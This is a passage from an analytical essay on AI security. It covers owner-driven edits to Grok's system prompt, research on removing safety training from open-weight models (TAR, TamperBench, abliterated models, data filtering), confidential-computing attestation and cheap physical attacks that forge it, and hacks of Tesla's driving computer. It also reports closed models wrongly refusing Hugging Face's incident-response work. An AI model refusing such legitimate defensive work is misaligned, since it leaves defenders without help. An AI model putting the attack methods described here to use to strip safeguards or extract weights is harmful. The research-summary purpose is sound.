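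These controls disrupt engineers' work far less than isolating model weights does. Every engineer can still read the prompt and propose changes, though a small edit might take an hour or two instead of a few minutes. For an urgent safety fix, the company can run a shorter set of tests first and the rest after release.

### When the order comes from the top

None of this would have stopped the authorised changes. In June 2025, after Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tended to be more deadly, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. When another user asked about the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns, according to New England Public Media (2025).

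The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a test of how such edits changed Grok's answers. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using xAI's system prompts from different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say with the May prompt but blamed the left with the 6 July prompt. By 11 July the edits had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on social issues such as abortion. A business version of Grok that lacked these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

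The test is good evidence that the prompts changed Grok's answers, because the reporters varied the prompt on purpose. It is weaker evidence about who ordered each edit. Fortune wrote on 8 July that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the changes. But several of them followed his public complaints, and according to Maginative, he wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve Grok's problems through the system prompt.

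An owner may reasonably decide that a chatbot should have a political outlook, much as a newspaper's owner can. That decision is harder to defend when the company advertises the product as neutral and users can't see the instructions behind an answer. The system prompt can also hold safety instructions about violence or weapons, so a leader who can rewrite it overnight can weaken those instructions for everyone, or order an unrestricted version for a few people.

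Approval by a second person gives little protection here, since the reviewer works for the person who wants the change. The edit would have a valid signature and appear in the log as properly authorised. A company could require a board committee to approve changes to its most important safety instructions, but an owner who controls the board can replace its members. Stopping such an owner requires at least one check by people the owner cannot dismiss.

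An outside auditor with access to the live prompt and its log could do part of this job. The auditor would not need a veto over ordinary edits. It could repeat a fixed set of tests after each change, publish any large shift in Grok's answers, and tell a regulator if a safety instruction disappeared. The company could keep rules for detecting abuse out of the public version and show them only to the auditor. This arrangement would barely slow the company down, but it would deter only leaders who care about exposure or face legal consequences.

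Auditing the prompt would also miss changes made through training. Musk complained that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" for the prompt to correct, and expected the next model to be much better. Retraining takes longer than editing the prompt and involves more employees who might object. But it puts the new behaviour in the weights, so there is no line of text for an outsider to find.

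## Published weights: training safeguards that survive modification

xAI could take back a bad edit to Grok because the model ran on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, and the only safeguards left are those in the weights themselves. Researchers have spent several years trying to make these safeguards survive further training by whoever downloads the model. They have had little success with refusals and more with leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

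### Why refusals come off so easily

Publishing a model's weights is permanent because people keep and share their copies, as Meta found when its LLaMA weights leaked in 2023. Deleting a model's page from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, leaves every existing copy working. The site hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Licences offer little help, and *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's models despite a licence that expressly prohibited it.

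A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers later teach it to refuse harmful requests, using far less data, and this seldom erases that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. A little more training can remove the wrapper. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few harmful examples can be enough.

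Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that the developer acts once, before release, while the attacker controls every change afterwards, including how long to keep modifying the model.

People who want a model without safeguards often don't have to remove them, because someone else already has. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", meaning that someone has disabled their refusals. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security firm Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version.

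In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice published a test of Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3. Curry (2026), in *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes*, writes that both models responded to requests about creating a biological weapon and building malware to steal credit card data. According to the law firm Akerman, a Financial Times journalist removed Llama 3.3's safety training in under ten minutes, using a ready-made tool and no specialist hardware. Akerman mentions only "a modified version" of Gemma 3 and gives no time for it, so the ten-minute figure applies only to Llama 3.3.

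The newspaper's test shows that the models stopped refusing, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous they became, because a journalist can check whether a program runs but cannot easily check whether a lethal dose given by a model is correct.

### Training a model against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method meant to make a model's safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning. TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. It makes a temporary copy, attacks the copy with a short run of fine-tuning, and measures how much dangerous knowledge comes back. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would recover less, and repeats the process hundreds of times.

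In mathematical terms, TAR looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

*λ*₁ · E[*L*₁(*a*(*θ*); *D*₁)] + *λ*₂ · *L*₂(*θ*; *D*₂), with each *a* drawn from *A*.

The first part keeps harmful performance low after an attack, and the second keeps the model useful.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *θ* | The weights that the developer will publish |
| *A* | The set of attacks that the developer chooses to simulate |
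| *a*(*θ*) | The weights after one of those attacks |
| E | The average over the simulated attacks |
| *D*₁ | Text about the dangerous subject |
| *L*₁ | A loss that is low when the attacked model performs badly on *D*₁ |
| *D*₂ | Ordinary, harmless text |
| *L*₂ | A loss that is low when the unattacked model still performs well on *D*₂ |
| *λ*₁, *λ*₂ | Numbers that set how much each part counts |

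The usefulness loss has two ingredients:

*L*₂(*θ*; *D*₂) = E[*ℓ*(*θ*, *x*) + ‖*h*(*θ*, *x*) − *h*(*θ*₀, *x*)‖²].

E is the average over passages *x* from *D*₂, and *ℓ* is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. *θ*₀ is the model's weights before the simulated attacks began, and *h* is the list of numbers the model computes internally when processing *x*. The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance between two such lists. Keeping this distance small stops the model's handling of harmless text from changing much.

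For dangerous knowledge, *L*₁ is the negative of entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If a model gives four tokens 25 per cent each, the entropy is about 1.39 and *L*₁ is about −1.39. If it gives one token 97 per cent and the other three 1 per cent each, *L*₁ is about −0.17. Minimising *L*₁ therefore pushes the attacked copy towards guessing.

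Tamirisa and colleagues first tried maximising the attacker's training loss. The model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. When they used entropy instead, the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout the attack.

The next table compares two candidate sets of weights, using invented losses. *λ*₁ is 4 and *λ*₂ is 1, the values Tamirisa and colleagues used for biology.

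| | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|
| *L*₁ after simulated attack 1 | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| *L*₁ after simulated attack 2 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Average *L*₁ | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| *L*₂ | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Total, 4 × average *L*₁ + *L*₂ | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| *L*₁ after an attack outside *A* | −0.2 | −0.2 |

TAR would select Y, which has the lower total even though it is less useful. The total excludes the last row, so the developer would not learn from the training that an attack outside *A* could restore all of Y's dangerous knowledge.

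No developer can include every possible attack in *A*, because an attacker can vary the examples, the size of each training step (one small adjustment of the weights), the method and the duration. Developers also keep the simulated attacks short to limit the computing needed. Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks of 64 steps. Simulating 10,000 steps would take more than 150 times as much computing for each attack.

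The researchers tested the finished models, versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with up to 26 attacks. Most attacks lasted 500 steps, and many were of a kind that TAR had not simulated. The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions on expert subjects close to weapons work, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

| WMDP subject | Undefended | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks, on average | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge with TAR |
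|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR was an advance, since the best of the other methods tested let the biology score climb back to 61.3 per cent. But it lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points, and it was less reliable against unusual step sizes and against fine-tuning that trains only a small part of the model. It also did much less to protect refusals. After five attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 per cent against the ordinary one.

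According to Zloczower and colleagues, a team led by Xiangyu Qi repeated the tests of TAR and a similar method with different random seeds, training software, schedules or data, and these changes overturned the original conclusions.

### TamperBench: 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

Each team developing defences chose its own attacks and measures to test them, which made the teams' claims hard to compare. Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, observe that developers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best results confirmed by other teams reach only several hundred. In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench to test all teams' models in the same way.

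Researchers tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. Two kinds involved fine-tuning on harmless data, as a business might do for its own purposes. Six used harmful examples in various forms. The last altered the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing its weights. For each pairing of a model and an attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most damaging one.

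The StrongREJECT scoring system rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The researchers also tested each model on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, and counted an attack only if the model's score fell by no more than a tenth. Otherwise, they could have mistaken a broken model for a dangerous one. When they removed this limit, one attack on Qwen3-8B raised harmfulness as far as it could but cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 per cent.

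For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74. Average harmfulness across the models was between 0.76 and 0.84 for each of the six attacks that used harmful examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, but much less. For the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average harmfulness was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks.

TAR did better than most defences, lowering the worst score by 0.12. However, the model defended with TAR answered only about 18 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from failing to follow the answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

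Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. None withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Two cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed at 0.70 or more.

Some defences did work against a much weaker attacker, limited to 64 training steps and data in which only 2 per cent of the examples were harmful. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. This is useless for published weights, because nobody can limit how long a stranger trains them. It could help a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service, which can limit the training and screen the examples.

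Most of the models were small by current standards. In preliminary tests, Hossain and colleagues raised Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, so there is no sign that size alone makes a model safe. They did not test models that had never learned the dangerous material.

### What happens when the attacker keeps going

In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens if the attacker trains for longer. They reviewed 15 defences and found that all use one or more of four designs, each with a built-in limit.

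| Design | What the developer does before release | Why it can wear off |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Trains the model to stay safe under small changes | Longer training makes larger changes |
| Removal of information | Scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful topics | Training can rebuild what was scrambled |
| Simulated attack | Trains against the result of a short attack, as TAR does | The real attack can last longer |
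| Self-destruction by coupling | Ties harmful learning to a loss of general ability | Nothing maintains the tie after release |

They tested six of the defences, none from the second row, on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. The attack trained each model on 9,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, going through them three times in 3,375 steps. They ran it at three step sizes for each combination of defence and model, which made 72 runs with a defence, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run.

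All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. Their StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases between 0.022 and 0.520. The defences made practically no difference on Llama-3.1 at the largest step size, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model reached 0.528.

Some individual results differ from the averages. In one run with the model Zephyr, a self-destructing defence called CTRAP let harmfulness rise from 0.028 to 0.521, while general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. That loss of ability probably wouldn't have been enough to make an attacker give up. A defence called VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but it had already cut the model's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack, so the developer would have borne most of the loss.

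The researchers ran each attack only once with each group of settings, and they used a single set of harmful examples. They also acknowledge that VAA might fail if the attack continued for longer. The main finding is still hard to dismiss, because the attack was deliberately simple and a determined attacker could also adapt the data or the method to the defence.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

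If later training cannot reliably suppress dangerous knowledge, a developer can try to avoid teaching it to the model at all. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this for biology related to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model received all the text, and others received versions with documents on that subject filtered out.

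The filter had to use little computing because the training data contained hundreds of millions of documents. A language model first compiled a list of warning terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 scientific documents. A simple program then searched the training data for these terms and passed about 92 per cent of documents without further checks because they contained too few. A small classifier could sort the rest into documents about the dangerous subject and documents about ordinary biology. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the computing that training needed.

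The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search caught. This discarded 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. They replaced the lost text so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions in WMDP right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model the options together, and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder version, and they showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

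The team then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filters had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics.

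O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still not a large amount. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $136 at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, and an attacker could afford to continue for much longer. They expect good training material to be harder to get, because the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. This is plausible but unproven, since nobody knows how much expert material an attacker would need. They did not release the documents that their filters had removed, which would have given an attacker a ready-made collection.

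The clearest weakness of filtering is that someone can give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with Claude's help and preceded each with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models, which had never learned the subject, could use the abstracts to answer well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the team combined the two defences.

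| Attack | Filtered data | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the dangerous subject | Resists | Fails | Resists |
| Putting the answer in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Both attacks together | Fails | Fails | Fails |

O'Brien and colleagues note that the model adds little if anyone can find the information with a search engine. The danger is greater if an agent can collect scattered papers, work out which ones matter and connect them for a person who couldn't do so alone. Their test does not measure that skill, because one abstract contained the whole answer.

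Filtering also works against only some dangers. When other researchers filtered out toxic writing, their models did not consistently resist attacks better. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with crime needs no special knowledge. By the same reasoning, filtering will probably work badly against cyberattacks. A model that learns to find and fix faults in programs has learned much of what an attacker needs, and a developer can hardly remove programming from the training data.

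A filtered model is less useful to honest specialists, such as vaccine scientists. They can make up for some of this by giving the model the relevant papers, but attackers can do the same, which limits the defence. A developer that runs a filtered model on its own servers could also connect it to a library restricted to vetted users.

It is unclear whether the method works on frontier models, because the experiment used small, text-only models with no training as chatbots. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". The evidence largely supports him on refusals, but attackers have to work much harder to restore knowledge that was left out of training. A developer planning to publish weights should therefore filter the most dangerous biology out of its training data, but it cannot rely on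 that alone.

### OpenAI's test before it published gpt-oss

A developer can also assume that attackers will remove every safeguard, and estimate how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web while it practised. For cyberattacks, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

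The result still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level beneath "Critical" in its risk framework. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, even when trained with OpenAI's own advanced methods. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or came close to its score.

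This is a better basis for a decision than testing whether the model refuses, because it still holds if the refusals are removed. Letting the model browse the web was also sensible, since the main gap in data filtering is that a model can still get the missing information from outside sources. Few developers have published anything similar. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that leading developers of open-weight models had not disclosed rigorous tests with the safeguards removed, and that Meta generally gave no figures for its Llama models' dangerous abilities.

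However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and its result describes what its staff could achieve in 2025. Later training methods or better tools might draw more capability from the same weights.

Its comparison with other open-weight models can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases. Publishing a model only slightly more dangerous than those people can already download adds little risk. But if ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous skills, they add 30 points in total, even though each can call its own contribution marginal. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit above which it will not publish, whatever others have done. OpenAI's High level could serve as that limit.

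### What people gain from models they can modify

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models. The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks", but argued that such models make advanced AI more accessible and help people find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic did not sign, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that "the opposite" seemed at least as likely to him.

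Both sides have commercial interests. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to models that nobody else can run. The letter has a strong case on research, because the tampering experiments described here required access to weights. Hossain and colleagues were able to test 21 models from several developers without asking permission, and they found that defences with good published results failed. Amodei's point also concerns whether safeguards can be removed, and any user may still be able to remove one that researchers understand perfectly.

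Users also gain privacy and control. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. A small firm can adapt a model to its own language or trade. Neither has to worry that the developer will change or withdraw the model. Özcan and colleagues find few studies that measure the economic value of open-weight models, and infer that value mainly from the benefits of open-source software.

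Hugging Face's response to a break-in on its servers by OpenAI's agents in July illustrates the argument about defence. Its staff needed to reverse-engineer the attack by working out from the traces what the attackers' programs had done. According to CBS News, the guardrails on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified this work as an attempt to exploit a system and blocked it. The company used open-weight models to help with the investigation instead.

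That is good evidence that overly broad refusals can hurt defenders when they most need help, but weaker evidence that powerful weights have to be public. Anthropic's later Defense access covers this kind of work for vetted security teams. However, it helps only those who have applied in advance, and many small organisations will think of applying only after an attack. Until approval takes hours instead of weeks, an open-weight model on their own machines is a sensible backup.

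### When open models are four months behind

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. Its 2024 estimate was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to Özcan and colleagues. If the newer estimate is right, then about four months after a closed model becomes dangerously capable, a similarly capable model without working refusals may be available to everyone.

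Epoch's four-month lag would have put an open equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, in August. Anthropic's own estimate in June was longer, at 6 to 12 months. The two estimates measure different things. Epoch's is for general ability, and an open model can catch up in one skill while remaining behind in another. Moonshot, for example, says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

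By the autumn, developers were still far behind in patching the software flaws that Anthropic and its partners had found. At that pace, a four-month lag is too short to fix the rest, so attackers using an open-weight model with Mythos's skills would have many unpatched flaws to exploit.

Although the lag is short, a developer that holds back a model can still delay open access to similar capabilities, even if another developer later publishes a comparable model. The next-best open model may be several months further behind, and few companies can train models near the frontier, so each decision counts. But a company acting alone cannot gain much time. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish, with minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose that developers open their models in stages as they demonstrate safety.

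Developers who publish a model's weights also lose the ability to monitor how it is used. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned and reported the accounts. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer would not have seen what they were doing.

For most current models, these risks do not outweigh the benefits. A model that stays well below the High level even after determined fine-tuning gives an attacker little help, and thousands of researchers and businesses can use it. Developers should keep the weights of models above that level closed, because refusals will not survive fine-tuning and filtering covers only part of the danger.

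If a model is near the limit, its developer could first offer it through an API for several months, watching for misuse and letting outside teams attack the weights under supervision, with budgets and methods the teams choose. Customers who need to modify the model would have to wait, and some would leave for competitors who publish sooner. But the developer would learn how dangerous the model can become before anyone else has a copy.

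## Hardware that resists inspection: confidential computing and Tesla's driving computer

Some customers cannot send their data to a developer's servers but need a model whose weights the developer will not publish. Special hardware is meant to let someone else keep the machine and use the model without being able to read or change it. A server operator may run a model that belongs to another company, and a car owner has a complete AI system in the car. In both cases the developer relies on a chip to keep secrets from the person who has the machine.

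### One request through a sealed server

Google offers its Gemini models for use in customers' own data centres, according to NVIDIA, which supplies the chips. This is meant for public bodies, hospitals and banks with strict rules about where their data may go. The models' weights are then on the customer's premises. Ordinary encryption protects them on a disk or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to calculate with them.

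Confidential computing restricts decryption to a protected area, called an enclave, whose memory even the operating system cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model this way. For example, if a hospital wants to run a model on its own server, the developer gives it the encrypted weights but keeps the key in a separate key service.

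When the server starts, it loads a small program for running models into the enclave. The chip computes a fingerprint of that program and the software beneath it, adds a public key that the enclave has just created, and signs the result, which is called an attestation. The key service checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the developer approved. If both checks pass, the service encrypts the key that decrypts the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it. The hospital's other software relays the encrypted key, but only the enclave can decrypt it.

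The enclave now decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link. A doctor's computer can check the same attestation and encrypt a question so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave decrypts the question, has the model answer it, and returns the encrypted answer. As NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual requests.

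Attestation can also make access to the weights depend on keeping the safeguards. If the approved program includes a filter for dangerous requests and the hospital's administrator deletes the filter, the program's fingerprint changes and the key service withholds the key.

But a matching fingerprint proves only which program is running, and a program with a flaw that leaks the weights would still pass. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone involved to be able to read the program's source code, and ideally to rebuild it and get exactly the same file. The source code can be shared because the program contains no secrets of its own, so many engineers and outside reviewers can work on it without access to the weights.

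### What the operator still sees and controls

The hospital's software carries every message to and from the enclave, so the hospital can see when messages arrive and how large they are. The hospital can also shut the system down. Some services decrypt customers' questions before they reach the enclave, so the operator can read the questions and answers, although the weights remain protected.

Letting only the enclave read the questions protects patients' privacy, but it also prevents the developer from searching its logs for people who are planning an attack. A filter inside the enclave can still block individual requests. Finding a pattern across many users is harder, unless the program also counts suspicious requests and reports the totals. The enclave does not prevent jailbreaking, and a customer can still collect the model's answers for distillation.

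The developer also has to decide where to keep the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places.

| Where the key is | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | Easiest to set up, and may already support attestation | Someone who takes over the developer's administrator account can change the rules and decrypt the weights |
| The developer's own key server | The cloud provider cannot change the rules | The developer has to build it securely and connect it over an outside network |
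| Inside an enclave | The key never leaves the protected area | Hardest to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

Only the last option meets RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5. For particularly risky models, the developer can also keep the key service offline and connect it only when an enclave needs to load the weights.

### How much slower it is

Anthropic names the security of its weights as one of two main reasons for adopting confidential computing. Whether other companies follow depends partly on how much it reduces performance. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested the older H100 chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200, and NVIDIA published figures for its B300.

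| Chip | Work | Loss of output with protection on |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Wang and colleagues) | Answering requests, two models on one chip | 15% and 17.5% |
| B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | Answering requests, well-configured software | 1–3% |
| B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | Answering requests, standard software | 30–40% |
| B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
| B300 (NVIDIA) | Answering requests, one large model | 1–7.5% |

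Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, but they divide the gap by the lower, confidential-computing figure, so their percentages measure the extra capacity an operator would need to serve the same traffic. NVIDIA advertises 98 per cent of normal performance, while the 14 results it published average about 96 per cent.

Confidential computing hardly slows the calculations. Most of the delay comes from communication, because the processor has to encrypt each instruction it sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 extra microseconds per instruction. In their test program, one step of text generation took 181 instructions, and protection lengthened the step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded all the instructions in advance and sent them as one package, the step took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it. Such improvements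 help training less, because the GPUs constantly exchange large amounts of encrypted data.

The three teams used different models and software, so the newer chips may not account for the whole difference. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the results, as do Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company called Confidential.ai. Even so, losing a few per cent of speed is worth it to protect a frontier model, so speed is no longer a good reason to leave weights unprotected on current chips while customers are using the model.

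### What cheap physical attacks did to the guarantee

In 2025 researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server could defeat these protections with inexpensive equipment. Intel's versions of the technology are called SGX and TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, broke all three on servers with newer DDR5 memory. Battering RAM, an attack by a team from KU Leuven and British universities, broke SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with older DDR4 memory.

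| | TEE.fail | Battering RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50, according to KU Leuven |
| Access needed | Physical access to the server | Physical access to the server |
| What the researchers obtained | Secret keys, including Intel attestation keys from fully updated machines | The ability to read and alter protected memory |
| Effect on NVIDIA's GPU protection | They ran AI programs without protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation | Not part of the reported results |

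Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Their result means hobbyists can carry out an attack that the industry had treated as a laboratory exercise.

The stolen attestation keys are the most serious part. An attacker can use one to sign a statement that an unprotected computer is a genuine enclave. A key from any suitable server works, so the attacker doesn't have to break into a guarded data centre. A key service that accepts every valid attestation could then release the key that decrypts a model's weights.

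Intel responded to Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption is not meant to prevent such attacks and that it would not list the problem as a vulnerability. It pointed to an optional mode on newer processors that adds protection. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue fixes for TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

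The researchers trace the weakness to a trade-off between the strength of the encryption and the amount of memory it can protect. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers used stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, too little to hold a large model. The server version protects up to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much, but with weaker encryption.

NVIDIA also excludes some physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its connections, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). The makers' position is defensible for a server in a guarded building, but much less convincing when companies promote the technology as a way to avoid trusting the operator, who is the person most likely to have physical access.

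### Proving where the machine is

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix and proposes checking who manages the machine. A data centre's owner records each processor's unique number and signs a certificate for it. A key service then checks the attestation as before and also compares the processor's number with the certificate. If an attacker forges an attestation with a key from a different server, the numbers do not match. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own chips, though AMD's is mainly for cloud companies.

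This is a sensible stopgap, but it requires some of the trust in the operator that confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. The certificate shows which company owns a processor, and the developer has to trust that company to guard it well. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, such as a bribed technician.

Guards do not stop every attack, because some need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports one such attack, which extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. A key service should therefore refuse keys to older chips with known faults, as well as to chips in unknown locations.

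Confidential computing is still worth using in a data centre with good physical security, where it makes theft much harder for a remote hacker or an administrator who cannot touch the machines. It gives much weaker protection in a customer's building. A hospital is unlikely to steal a model, but technicians, contractors or burglars may be able to reach the server. Developers should therefore install only models whose theft they could tolerate at customers' sites, and keep models like Mythos 5 in buildings whose physical security they can check.

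### The computer in a Tesla

Car makers cannot choose who has physical access to their cars. Tesla's cars contain a computer for Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and for a more advanced version sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), which still requires driver supervision. The computer stores Tesla's software and the weights of its driving models, and the car's owner can have physical access to it for years.

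Several controls make Tesla's driving computer hard to inspect or alter. With secure boot, a small program built into the chip checks the digital signature of the next program before starting it, and each program does the same for the one after it until the whole system is running. Keysight (2024) explains that a security unit on Tesla's chip verifies the software in this way. Updates are also signed, so the car should reject software that Tesla has not approved. Encrypted storage prevents someone who removes a memory chip from reading its contents.

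Tesla protects the weights on its newer computer much as a developer would protect them on a confidential server. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues describe in *Glitching AP4* how the car requests the decryption key and Tesla sends it in a form that only that car's chip can open. The decrypted weights stay in memory reserved for the processor that runs the models.

In December 2023 a team from the Technical University of Berlin announced that it had gained full control of a Tesla Autopilot computer. The researchers could extract any code and user data from it, along with a key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers, according to *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Communication Congress, 2023). The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode* reports that the team spent a few hundred euros on tools and bought a circuit board from a scrap dealer.

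They also confirmed that a hidden setting called "Elon Mode" exists. Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* describes it as allowing hands-free use of FSD. Hiding a setting like this is a poor safeguard, because anyone who gains control of the computer may be able to switch it on. A company that wants to test a car without the usual driver checks should put that function in separate test software and leave it out of the cars it sells.

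Work on the newer computer suggests that encrypting the weights did not stop attackers from being able to copy them. Kühnapfel and colleagues found that Tesla had added no new defence against their type of attack, and they list the key that protects the weights as extractable. The chip's most basic secret keys appeared to be safe. The attack needs physical access to each computer, so it doesn't give anyone control of a fleet, but access to one car is enough to copy the driving model.

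### Devices that fool the car

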